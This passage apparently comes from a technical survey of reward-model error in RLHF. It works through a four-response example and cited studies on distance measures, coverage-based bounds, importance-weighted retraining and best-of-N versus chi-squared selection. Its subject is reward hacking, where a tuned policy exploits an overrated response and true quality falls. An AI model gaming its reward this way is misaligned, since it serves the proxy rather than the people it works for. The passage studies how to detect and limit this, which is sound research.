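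The analyst still has to choose the weights. With equal weights in the four-response example, the true rewards for A to D (0, 1, 2 and −3) already average zero. The learned rewards average 2, and subtracting this leaves −2, −1, 0 and 3. The squares in each set add up to 14 and the products of the paired rewards add up to −10, so the correlation is −10/14, or −0.71. With the reference probabilities as weights, the covariance is 0.4355 and the variances are 0.7275 and 0.7771, so the correlation is 0.58.

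| Weights | Correlation | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| All responses equal | −0.71 | 0.93 |
| Policy tilted by the learned reward, β = 1 | −0.81 | 0.95 |

The same two rewards are moderately similar or nearly opposite, depending on how much weight D gets. Equal weights look safer in this example but would work badly for text, because almost all possible strings are gibberish. An equally weighted distance would mostly measure how a reward model scores text that no policy produces. EPIC's first step has a similar problem, since it depends on the rewards for impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

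Reference weights have the opposite fault, because they can make the distance small when the potential loss is large. If D appeared once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 100, with A making up the difference, the correlation would be 0.995 and the distance 0.05. The learned reward would still be higher for "always answer D" than for "always answer C", and switching from C to D loses the entire achievable range. STARC's theorem remains true with these weights, but U would have to be at least 19, compared with about 2 for the original probabilities, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss unless U is known.

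Normalising also discards the scale of the scores, so a reward model that doubles every true score is at distance zero from the true reward. A distance of zero guarantees that both rewards order policies the same way, which is enough for best-of-N selection, but their tilted policies may still differ.

### Policies that stay near the reference

STARC's worst case covers every policy, including one that always answers D. A KL penalty keeps the tuned policy away from such extremes. At β = 2, the tuned policy is slightly better than the reference, even though the equally weighted distance is close to its maximum.

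Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that suits this situation better. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, which must be positive, and let σ_true and σ_learned be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The χ² divergence is the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the tuned policy's own responses. It rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. In the example, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.055 at β = 2, and the actual gain is 0.062. Lowering β to 1 raises the χ² divergence from 0.58 to 12.2 and lowers the bound to −1.02, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The actual gain is then −0.85.

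Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The two were correlated on the starting policy's responses. Training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it from 16.4 to 16.8 and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is well within the variation between runs.

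Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, which tightens the guarantee at β = 2 to 0.059. They note that the correlation does not limit the true reward of anything the reference policy never produces.

A developer would have to estimate ρ from a sample, and samples can miss rare responses. A hundred draws from the example's reference policy have a 37% chance of containing no D, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1.

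### Scoring a reward model without the true reward

All these methods need true scores for at least some responses. A gold reward model can supply them. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the gold model plus the gold model's distance from the true reward, but nobody knows that last distance for human preferences. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly recommends these distance measures for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards.

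Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, use comparisons in place of the true reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient takes a candidate reward and a set of trajectory pairs (records of an agent's states and actions), with one trajectory in each pair preferred and the other rejected. They assume that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward, and all the rejected ones from a single worse policy.

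The calculation first trains a poor policy by imitating the rejected trajectories. From the preferred trajectories, it estimates how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards. It then repeatedly multiplies the poor policy's action probabilities by exp(estimated advantage / α), where α controls the step size, and renormalises. If the estimates are exact, every round provably improves the policy until it matches the expert, which gives a sequence of policies in a known order of quality. The candidate reward is used to score trajectories sampled from each policy, and the coefficient is the rank correlation between the candidate's ordering and the known one, averaged over starting states. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. The method trains policies by imitation, but it uses the same sequence for every candidate and never trains a policy on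 a candidate reward.

Wang, Ou and colleagues tested it in a grid world, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated running robot. They built five rewards for each task. The table gives the robot results, alongside a STARC distance and TAC, an older test that uses only pairwise preferences.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance (lower is better) | TAC | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
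| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The coefficient ranked the rewards in the intended order on both tasks, while TAC separated only the useless reward from the rest. STARC gave the shaped reward a distance of 0.67, although in theory the exact distance is 0. Sampling error is a likely cause, as with the earlier estimate of 0.90. Wang, Ou and colleagues determined the intended order by how they built the rewards, and they did not report how well policies trained on the five rewards performed. The results therefore show that the coefficient can detect deliberate changes to a reward, but a correlation with regret would be stronger evidence.

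They did not test language models, whose preference data fit the assumptions poorly. Both responses in a pair often come from the same model, and the preferred one is only the better of the two, not an expert's work.

Wang, Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only within the range that the supplied trajectories cover. In the four-response example, suppose the ladder starts at the reference policy and each step tilts the policy further toward the true reward. D becomes rarer at every step, and the average learned reward rises from 0.73 at the reference policy to 0.86 at β = 4, 1.02 at β = 2 and 1.33 at β = 1. The learned reward ranks all the policies on the ladder correctly and scores a perfect 1, but tuning on it at β = 1 makes the policy worse than the reference.

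## From weighted prediction error to policy value

In the four-response example, the error on D barely affects an average over the reference policy's responses. To predict the tuned policy's value, an error measure has to give more weight to the responses that tuning makes common. Higuchi and colleagues use a short calculus argument, which shows when an error lowers the tuned policy's value, to bound the lost value by a weighted prediction error.

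### How an error changes the policy's value

Write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the learned reward and e for the error, r̂ − r*. In the example, e is 8 for D and 0 for the other responses. Suppose that the error enters gradually, through a mixed reward

r_t(y) = r*(y) + t · e(y)

with t running from 0 (the true reward) to 1 (the learned reward). Let π_t be the reference policy tilted by r_t at a fixed β. Its probabilities change with t at the rate

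d log π_t(y) / dt = (1/β) · (e(y) − average of e under π_t)

A response becomes more likely if its error is above the average and less likely if it is below. Multiplying each change in probability by the true reward and adding up gives the change in the policy's value:

dJ(π_t) / dt = (1/β) · Cov_t(r*, e)

Cov_t is the covariance over responses drawn from π_t. Errors lower the value when the overrated responses are the poor ones. An error that is the same for every response has no effect, because its covariance with anything is zero. Errors can also raise the value. The reward model that doubles every true score has e = r*, so the covariance is the variance of the true reward, which is positive. This explains the negative regret.

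The changes from t = 0 to t = 1 add up to the difference in value between the policy tilted by the true reward and the one tilted by the learned reward. In the example at β = 1, the path looks like this.

| t | Score of D | Probability of D | Policy value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.02% | 1.33 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.29 | −0.34 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6.9% | 1.03 | −2.22 |
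| 1 | 5 | 35% | −0.20 | −7.92 |

Adding half of the error lowers the policy's value by only 0.04, while adding the last quarter lowers it by 1.23. The covariance is nearly zero at the start of the path because the true-reward policy almost never gives D. Anyone who measured the error only there would expect it to do no harm.

The same calculation applies to a policy that starts at the reference and moves away as β falls. As 1/β rises from zero, the policy's value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r* and r̂ under the current policy. A small first step therefore raises the value exactly when this covariance is positive at the reference. In the example, the covariance at the reference is 0.44, so the predicted gain at β = 4 is about 0.11, close to the actual 0.09. As β falls, D becomes more common and the covariance shrinks, reaching zero near β = 2.9, where the gain peaks at 0.10.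 Below about β = 1.7, the tuned policy is worse than the reference.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the covariance identity to give a condition for over-optimisation. The learned reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls if the score used for tilting has positive covariance with the learned reward and zero or negative covariance with the true reward. If the score is the learned reward itself, its covariance with the learned reward is a variance, which is never negative, so tilting cannot lower the learned reward.

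*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact formula for steps of any size. The gain over the reference equals the covariance, under the reference policy, of the true reward with the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y). At β = 1, this ratio is 0.24 for A, 0.65 for B, 1.8 for C and 35 for D. The reference policy rarely produces D, but D's ratio is large enough to make the covariance −0.85.

### The bound and its coverage factor

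Nobody can compute these covariances without the true reward. Higuchi and colleagues replace them with a product of simpler quantities. Choose a distribution ν over responses, which sets how much each response's error counts. Then the value lost through errors in the learned reward is at most

(2M / β) · κ · err_ν

M is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The weighted error, err_ν, is the root-mean-square of e(y) − c under ν, with the constant c that makes it smallest. The coverage factor, κ, measures how well ν covers the path from the true-reward policy to the learned one:

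κ = average over t from 0 to 1 of √(average under ν of (π_t(y) / ν(y))²)

It equals 1 if every policy on the path coincides with ν, and it grows if some policy on the path often gives responses that are rare under ν.

The proof takes three steps. First, subtracting any constant c from the error leaves the covariance unchanged. Second, a response's true reward differs from the policy's average by at most 2M, so the covariance is at most 2M times the average absolute error under π_t. Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the root-mean-square error under ν times the root-mean-square of π_t(y) / ν(y).

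At β = 1, M is 3 in the example and the actual loss is 1.53. The table gives the bound for three choices of ν.

| Distribution ν | Weighted error | Coverage factor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tilted by the true reward | 0.11 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Policy tilted by the learned reward | 3.8 | 1.2 | 27 |

All three bounds hold, but only the first is informative, because no two policies in the example can differ in value by more than 5. That bound is still almost twice the actual loss, partly because it uses 2M, which is 6 here, although no true reward can be more than 5 away from a policy's average. Using 5 instead would lower the bound to 2.4.

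A weighted error of 0.11 is small when true rewards range from −3 to 2, but a small error is reassuring only when coverage is also good. Suppose another reward model scores C at 1.78 instead of 2 and gets everything else right. Its error under the true-reward policy is also 0.11, so the weighted error doesn't distinguish the two reward models. But its coverage factor is 1.0, the bound is 0.66 and the actual loss is only 0.08.

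Using the learned reward's policy for the weights would have exposed the error on D, but those weights can miss other errors. Suppose a third reward model scores C, the best response, at −5 and is right about everything else. A policy tuned on it almost never produces C, so the error on C gets almost no weight.

| Reward model | Error, true-reward weights | Error, learned-reward weights | Value lost |
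|---|---|---|---|
| Scores D at 5 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 1.53 |
| Scores C at −5 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Scores C at 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Weights from the true reward emphasise good responses, which helps detect those the reward model underrates, while weights from the learned reward emphasise responses the model scores highly, which helps detect poor ones it overrates. The coverage factor is needed because a single set of weights can miss one kind of error.

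### Coverage in related guarantees

Other guarantees combine an error and a coverage term in a similar way. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study a method that tunes a policy on preferences together with numerical ratings. They draw two responses from the policy that generated the data and measure how far the rated gap between them is from the true gap. Squaring and averaging gives an error in which constant shifts cancel, and it equals twice the squared weighted error above, with the data-generating policy as ν. If the ratings are more accurate than what the preferences alone would support, the tuned policy's shortfall in penalised value is at most a constant times

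√(coverage coefficient × error)

The coverage coefficient is the average probability ratio that Huang and colleagues use, but with the policy that generated the data in place of the reference policy. Viano and colleagues take its largest value over all policies that the learner could output. If the data come from the reference policy, the coefficient in the example is 1.8 for the true-reward policy at β = 1, 13 for the learned-reward policy, and 100 for the policy that always answers D. The value of 100 would enter the bound if the learner could output that last policy.

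Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a guarantee depending on coverage of all policies may be weak even against a comparator that the data cover well, because the learner might end up with another policy that the data cover poorly. A guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage avoids this problem. To obtain one, they train several policies on separate parts of the data and give each response a probability based on the policies' least favourable estimate. A response like D, which might look good by chance in a few comparisons, then needs a high estimate from every policy in the ensemble. Their proof applies to a finite set of prompts and responses.

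Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also has these ingredients, with the correlation under the reference policy as the measure of agreement and the χ² divergence as the measure of coverage (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise defines a tilted policy's coverage as its χ² divergence from the reference). Their formula divides by the correlation ρ, so a weaker correlation might seem to give a stronger guarantee. They prove that it cannot. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the guaranteed gain is at most

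((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ) · √χ²

and the factor in front of √χ² shrinks with the correlation. It is 0.32 at the example's correlation of 0.58 and 0.05 at a correlation of 0.1.

Strong coverage is a demanding assumption for language models. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) remark in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the coverage conditions behind guarantees for estimated reward parameters rarely hold in high dimensions.

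### The model behind the learning rates

The bound converts a weighted error into a loss of value, but it does not show how small that error can become with a given amount of data. Higuchi and colleagues show this in a simplified setting, the Gaussian single-index model, where a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers represents a prompt and response together. The true reward is a polynomial in the vector's component along one hidden direction, and it has a finite maximum. The training labels are numerical scores, each equal to the true reward plus bounded noise.

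The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of N neurons. In the first stage of training, each neuron learns a direction from examples weighted by exp(label / β₁). The second stage keeps these directions fixed and uses weighted regression to fit each neuron's contribution to the score. The temperature β₁ can differ from β₂, the temperature at which the developer later deploys the reward.

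Neurons start in random directions, and training needs a statistical signal to turn them towards the hidden one. Some rewards lack the simplest signals. For example, if z is the component along the hidden direction, the reward −(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) is uncorrelated with every non-constant polynomial in z of degree three or less. Ordinary training then needs on the order of d³ examples. Exponential weighting introduces the square of the label, which has a second-order signal, and so reduces the requirement to roughly d.

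Higuchi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β₁ above a threshold independent of d, a constant fraction of the neurons recover the hidden direction with high probability. Earlier analyses of a similar weighting required β₁ to grow with d, which would have made the weights nearly uniform and removed much of the benefit. Some threshold is still necessary because at a very low temperature, a few misleading examples with high labels would dominate early training. Lowering the temperature is safer once the neurons have found the direction.

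This model is far from a real reward model. A single direction determines quality, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are numbers instead of comparisons. The analysis also assumes that policy optimisation reaches the tilted policy exactly. The bounds omit constants that depend on the problem and the network, so the results are best read as showing how different sources of error scale.

### Label weights and proxy weights

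The regret against the true-reward policy at a target temperature β* has a temperature part, which comes from deploying at β₂ instead, and a learning part, which comes from errors in the learned reward. The bound applies to the learning part. Higuchi and colleagues add a truncation part, because a fitted polynomial can grow without limit far from the data and their analysis therefore restricts the policy to inputs within a fixed radius. The four-response example needs no truncation because it has only four possible responses.

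The value of the true-reward policy rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the true reward under that policy. The temperature part is therefore exactly the integral of this variance over 1/β from 1/β₂ to 1/β*. At low temperatures, it depends on the shape of the reward near its maximum. If the reward falls off quadratically there, the temperature part is about half the difference between β* and β₂. A flatter peak makes it smaller.

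For the learning part, Higuchi and colleagues compare two ways of weighting the regression. One, label weighting, multiplies each example's squared error by exp(y / β₂), where y is its observed label. Positive noise raises both the label and its weight, so the fitted scores come out too high. Because the noise has the same distribution everywhere, every score is too high by the same amount (0.31 if the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and β₂ = 1), and this shift cancels from the tilted policy. If annotators were less consistent about some kinds of response than others, the shift would differ between them and the reward model would favour the noisier kind.

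Surrogate weighting multiplies the squared error by exp(r₀ / β₂) instead, where r₀ is the score from a proxy reward that stays fixed during the fit. Higuchi and colleagues consider this closer to practice, where developers compute weights from a learned reward. The drawback is an extra factor, the largest amount by which tilting by the proxy multiplies any response's reference probability. The square root of this factor multiplies the error from the network's limited ability to represent the reward, and its fourth root multiplies the error from limited data. In the example at β = 1, the factor is 35 if the proxy is the learned reward, because tilting by that reward makes D 35 times as likely. Tilting by the true reward multiplies any response's probability by at most 2.7.

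The factor can grow quickly as the temperature falls. For a reward with a quadratic peak and the coverage factor held fixed, halving β₂ multiplies the two learning terms in the label-weighted bound by 3.4 (representation) and 2.6 (data). In the general surrogate-weighted bound, the same halving multiplies them by 64 and 11 if the hidden direction and the learned directions together span ten dimensions. These are worst cases, and a well-behaved proxy does better.

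Surrogate weighting can still be the better choice for some reward models, despite its weaker bound. With noiseless labels at β = 1, label weighting gives A a weight of 1, C 7.4 and D only 0.05, so the error in D's score has little effect on the regression. Using the faulty learned reward as the proxy gives D a weight of 148, and the new fit will correct D's score if the data include D with its true label. Higuchi and colleagues suggest updating the proxy after each block of data, but they analyse only a single block.

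Both bounds lead to the same advice about the deployment temperature. A developer first chooses a tolerance for the learning part and finds the range of temperatures at which its bound stays within that tolerance. More data widens this range. If the range includes the target β*, the developer uses β*. Otherwise, the best choice is the temperature in the range with the smallest combined loss from temperature and truncation.

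With a target of β* = 1 and the learned reward that overrates D, the trade-off looks like this.

| Deployment β | Loss from temperature | Loss from reward error | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Using the target temperature is by far the worst option. Regret is lowest at a temperature near 2.9 and changes little between 2 and 5, so choosing a temperature that is somewhat too high adds little regret here. But applying the rule requires an upper limit on the coverage factor at each temperature, which Higuchi and colleagues assume is available and do not estimate from the data.

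### Retraining with importance weights

Higuchi and colleagues report no experiments with language models, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tests a related idea on them. The paper starts from the observation that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses is the best available fit for those responses, but not for the policy's responses after it has changed. More data from the initial policy does not remove this mismatch if the reward model is too simple to reproduce human preferences exactly, because the model must then be inaccurate on some responses, and fitting places those errors on responses the initial policy rarely produces.

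Their method reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy π would be likely to produce. A pair with winner y_w and loser y_l gets the weight

(π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)) / (π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x))

Multiplying each pair's loss by this weight makes the expected loss equal to the expected loss on fresh comparisons from π. The formula does not contain the true reward, and the method needs no new responses or labels.

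The difficulty is variance. Ackermann and colleagues bound the extra loss of the fitted reward model by an expression proportional to the largest possible weight. In the example, with the learned-reward policy at β = 1 as π, a comparison of C with D has a weight of 62 and a comparison of A with B has a weight of 0.15. Fewer than four comparisons in a thousand involve C and D. By the usual formula, a thousand weighted comparisons have an effective sample size of about six.

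Long responses make this worse, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If tuning makes every token of a 106-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 176 times as likely. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 31,000.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore compress the weights. They first replace π_ref in the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the old distribution and 10% of the new, which caps the weights at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. The resulting weights vary very little. No pair can have a weight above 1.003, and a pair that has become 10⁴⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.91.

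Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so training alternates between the policy and the reward model. The policy trains on 100,000 samples, the reward model trains again on the reweighted comparisons, and the policy continues with the new reward model. Each stage also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the new reward model should be accurate near the latest policy.

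The experiments used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model, first to label the comparisons and later to measure how often a policy's response beat a reference response from the dataset. The table compares ordinary training with three stages of the new method for open models from the Pythia and Qwen families.

| Task and model | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | Three stages with reweighting |
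|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method won in every row, and again when a small GPT model replaced the gold model as labeller and judge (70.4% against 57.0%). The method increased total running time from 549 to 653 minutes. Only the first row averages several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the new method. The 28-point gain on Pythia 2.8B probably reflects a poor baseline run, since PPO did worse there than on the smaller Pythia model, and direct preference optimization reached 64.8%.

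It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In separate single runs on Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement therefore did not require reweighting, and the remainder is not much larger than the variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues also tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, which range from almost no weighting to a substantial amount. All beat PPO, with win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, but win rates did not rise steadily with stronger weighting.

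A toy experiment supports the principle more cleanly. A policy chose points on a plane, the reward model was a network with four hidden units, and the weights were not compressed. Ordinary training stalled as the reward model became inaccurate near the points the new policy chose, but retraining with weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. So importance weighting can work when the policies overlap enough. Policies that generate long text may not overlap enough, and compressing the weights to stabilize training also removes most of the correction.

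### What a developer can compute

A developer who has both the tuned policy and the policy that generated the comparisons can calculate the importance weights exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to any given response. The spread of the weights shows how many comparisons are effectively relevant to the tuned policy. This calculation is often impossible with public datasets. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Outsiders cannot obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they cannot compute the weights. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also distinguishes the prompts used for labelling from those used for evaluation. If their frequencies differ, exact weights would also have to include the ratio of those frequencies.

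Computing the weighted error requires true rewards, or at least scores from a gold model. Label weighting also requires numerical labels, which comparisons do not provide, although datasets such as UltraFeedback include ratings from a strong model. Developers can compute the coverage factor only in experiments with a gold reward, because the path it measures starts at the true-reward policy. They can, however, estimate how far the tuned policy has moved from the reference.

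Collecting new comparisons from the tuned policy avoids extreme weights but requires more labelling. In the example at β = 1, the reward model that overrates D is 98% accurate on pairs from the reference policy but only 54% accurate on pairs from the tuned policy, so a few dozen new labels would reveal the error. The reward model that scores C at −5 is 69% accurate on pairs from the reference policy but 99.8% accurate on pairs from the policy trained on it, because that policy hardly ever gives C. A developer therefore needs both sets of comparisons to catch both errors.

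## Best-of-N selection and the choice of error measure

To use a weighted prediction error, a developer must choose both the weights and what counts as an error. Best-of-N selection is convenient for studying the choice of error measure because it has a single setting, N, and no training run that could fail. The right measure depends on whether the developer wants responses with a high average reward or responses that usually win comparisons.

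The table shows both outcomes for the four-response example. The win rate is the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counted as half.

| N | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.65 | 1.33 | 74% |
| 7 | 7% | 1.99 | 1.44 | 79% |
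| 10 | 10% | 2.18 | 1.41 | 79% |
| 32 | 28% | 2.82 | 0.62 | 66% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.90 | −1.17 | 33% |

The true reward peaks at N = 7 and then falls, because best-of-N selects D whenever it is drawn. Selecting by the true reward would give 2.00 at N = 100, so the regret there is 3.17. At N = 32, the average true reward is slightly below that of the reference policy, but the selected response still wins about two comparisons in three. D's true reward is low enough to cancel the gains from C in the average, but each D counts as only one loss in the win rate.

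### Squared error and average reward

Huang and colleagues study the average true reward. They measure a reward model by its squared error, the average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over responses from the reference policy. Let s be the square root of this average. In the example only D contributes, so s² = 0.01 × 8² = 0.64 and s = 0.8.

Their results also depend on K, the average probability ratio that measures how well the reference policy covers the comparator (K is 5.3 for the policy that always answers C). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error on any policy's responses is at most s · √K, with K measured for that policy. For any selection method and any achievable K of at least 16, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the method's regret is at least ¼ · s · √K, however many responses it draws.

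For best-of-N, they prove that once N is large enough relative to K, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max · K · log(R_max / s) / N + s · √N

where rewards run from 0 to R_max. The first term covers the risk that N draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers errors in the scores. A response can win only if it is among the N draws, so selection multiplies its probability by at most N. The coverage of the best-of-N policy is therefore at most N, and its average error is at most s · √N. At N = 100 in the example, the average error is 0.63 × 8, or 5.1, and the limit is 8.

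A developer who balances the two terms gets a regret that grows as s^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable loss grows as s. If s is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors. A better proof would not close the gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of order s^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The gap arises because a developer needs a large N to find good responses but a small N to avoid rare responses with inflated scores.

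Best-of-N does better under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) instead of the average one. With the right N, the regret then grows with s, apart from a logarithmic factor. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, the comparator can be the reference policy restricted to correct answers. This makes every correct answer 1/p times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 1/p. When quality comes in degrees, the largest ratio can be exponentially greater than the average, and the guarantee is then very weak.

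### Selection with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, picks responses at random with probabilities

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ) / β)

where λ is the number that makes them add up to one. No other policy achieves a higher average learned reward minus β times half the χ² divergence from the reference.

The penalty comes from work on training by Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a KL penalty is too weak to stop over-optimisation. The χ² divergence is directly related to coverage, so it measures how far a reward model's accuracy under the reference policy carries over to another policy. Their training method changes one line of direct preference optimization, adding the probability ratio to its logarithm.

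At selection time, the penalty makes a response's probability grow linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With β = 1 in the example, λ is −0.27, D has a probability of 5%, and the policy is worth 1.09. Under the KL-tilted policy with the same β, D has a probability of 35%.

To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws N responses and estimates λ from their scores. It then goes through the draws one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to (r̂(y) − λ) / β, and returns the first one it accepts. In the example, it would always accept D, and would accept C 43% of the time, B 24% and A 5%. Extra draws make it more likely that the algorithm accepts something, but a later D cannot replace a response already accepted.

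The regret is at most a constant times

s · √K + β · K + s² / β

as long as N is somewhat larger than R_max / β. Setting β to s / √K brings the whole bound down to the order of s · √K, which matches the unavoidable loss. N does not appear, so the guarantee does not weaken as the developer draws more responses. Sampling from a KL-tilted policy in the same way could take a number of draws exponential in R_max / β.

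But a developer doesn't know s or K, and a bad β can do as much damage as a bad N. In the example, the χ² policy always answers with D at β = 0.01. The best β, about 0.73, gives a value of 1.25, less than the 1.44 that best-of-N reaches at N = 7.

### Experiments on checkable answers

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on problems from GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and resampled from these, using four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows each method's percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B. Best-of-N used N = 8,192.

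| Reward model | GSM8K, χ² method | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, χ² method | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the answers worse and the χ² method improved them. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-N did better than the χ² method on both tasks, although the difference on MATH is about the size of the standard errors. One GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined suggests that this is because the highest-scoring correct answers scored above every incorrect one under ArmoRM, so drawing more responses could only help and the χ² penalty was unnecessary.

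The comparison also favours the χ² method, because it used the best β for each case while N stayed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly once N is also tuned. This fits their theory, which predicts the largest advantage for the χ² method on open-ended tasks, whereas all these tasks have right and wrong answers. They also tried one open-ended benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, with 128 questions and five repetitions, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

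### Ranking errors and win rates

Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is the wrong measure for best-of-N, because rescaling a reward model changes its squared error but not the response it selects. Three reward models for the example show this.

| Reward model | Squared error | Pairwise error | True reward at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores D at 5, the rest correctly | 0.64 | 2% | 1.41 |
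| Scores D at 2.1, the rest correctly | 0.26 | 2% | 1.41 |
| Doubles every true reward | 1.15 | 0% | 1.88 |

The first two reward models always select the same response, but their squared errors differ by a factor of more than two. The reward model that doubles every true reward has the largest squared error, yet it always selects the best response. Putting the rewards on a common scale before measuring the error would solve this case. However, other changes that preserve the order, such as stretching only the top scores, would still change the squared error without changing the pairwise error.

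Their other argument is that the training data consists of people's choices, which don't directly show numerical rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to learn the rewards can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If one response wins more than 99% of the time, very few comparisons are needed to see that it is better, but a great many are needed to tell whether its reward is higher by 5 or by 6. A reward model fitted to comparisons may therefore reach a small pairwise error with far less data than it needs to reach a small squared error.

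A small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error either. Suppose 10% of responses are excellent and the rest are almost equally mediocre. If the reward model adds a tiny random error to each score, the squared error is close to zero. Sriraman and Block's construction shows that the pairwise error can still be above 20%, because the errors scramble the order of the mediocre responses.

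Sriraman and Block focus on rankings, so they measure regret in win rate. This regret is the comparator's win rate against the reference policy minus the selected policy's, both judged by the true reward. In the example, always answering with C wins 90.5% of comparisons, so best-of-N has a win-rate regret of 0.11 at N = 10 and 0.57 at N = 100.

### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Let ε be the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

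N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε)

The coverage term, E_M, adds up the amounts by which the comparator's probabilities exceed M times the reference probabilities. For the policy that always answers C, E_M is 1 − 4 × 0.19 = 0.24 at M = 4 and reaches zero at M = 5.3.

The proof goes from the comparator to the best-of-N policy in three steps:

1. Replace the comparator with a capped version, the closest policy that never gives a response more than M times its reference probability. This lowers the win rate by at most E_M. Then judge the capped policy by the learned reward instead of the true one. The cap makes disagreements between the two rewards at most M times as common as under the reference policy, so this changes the win rate by at most M · ε.
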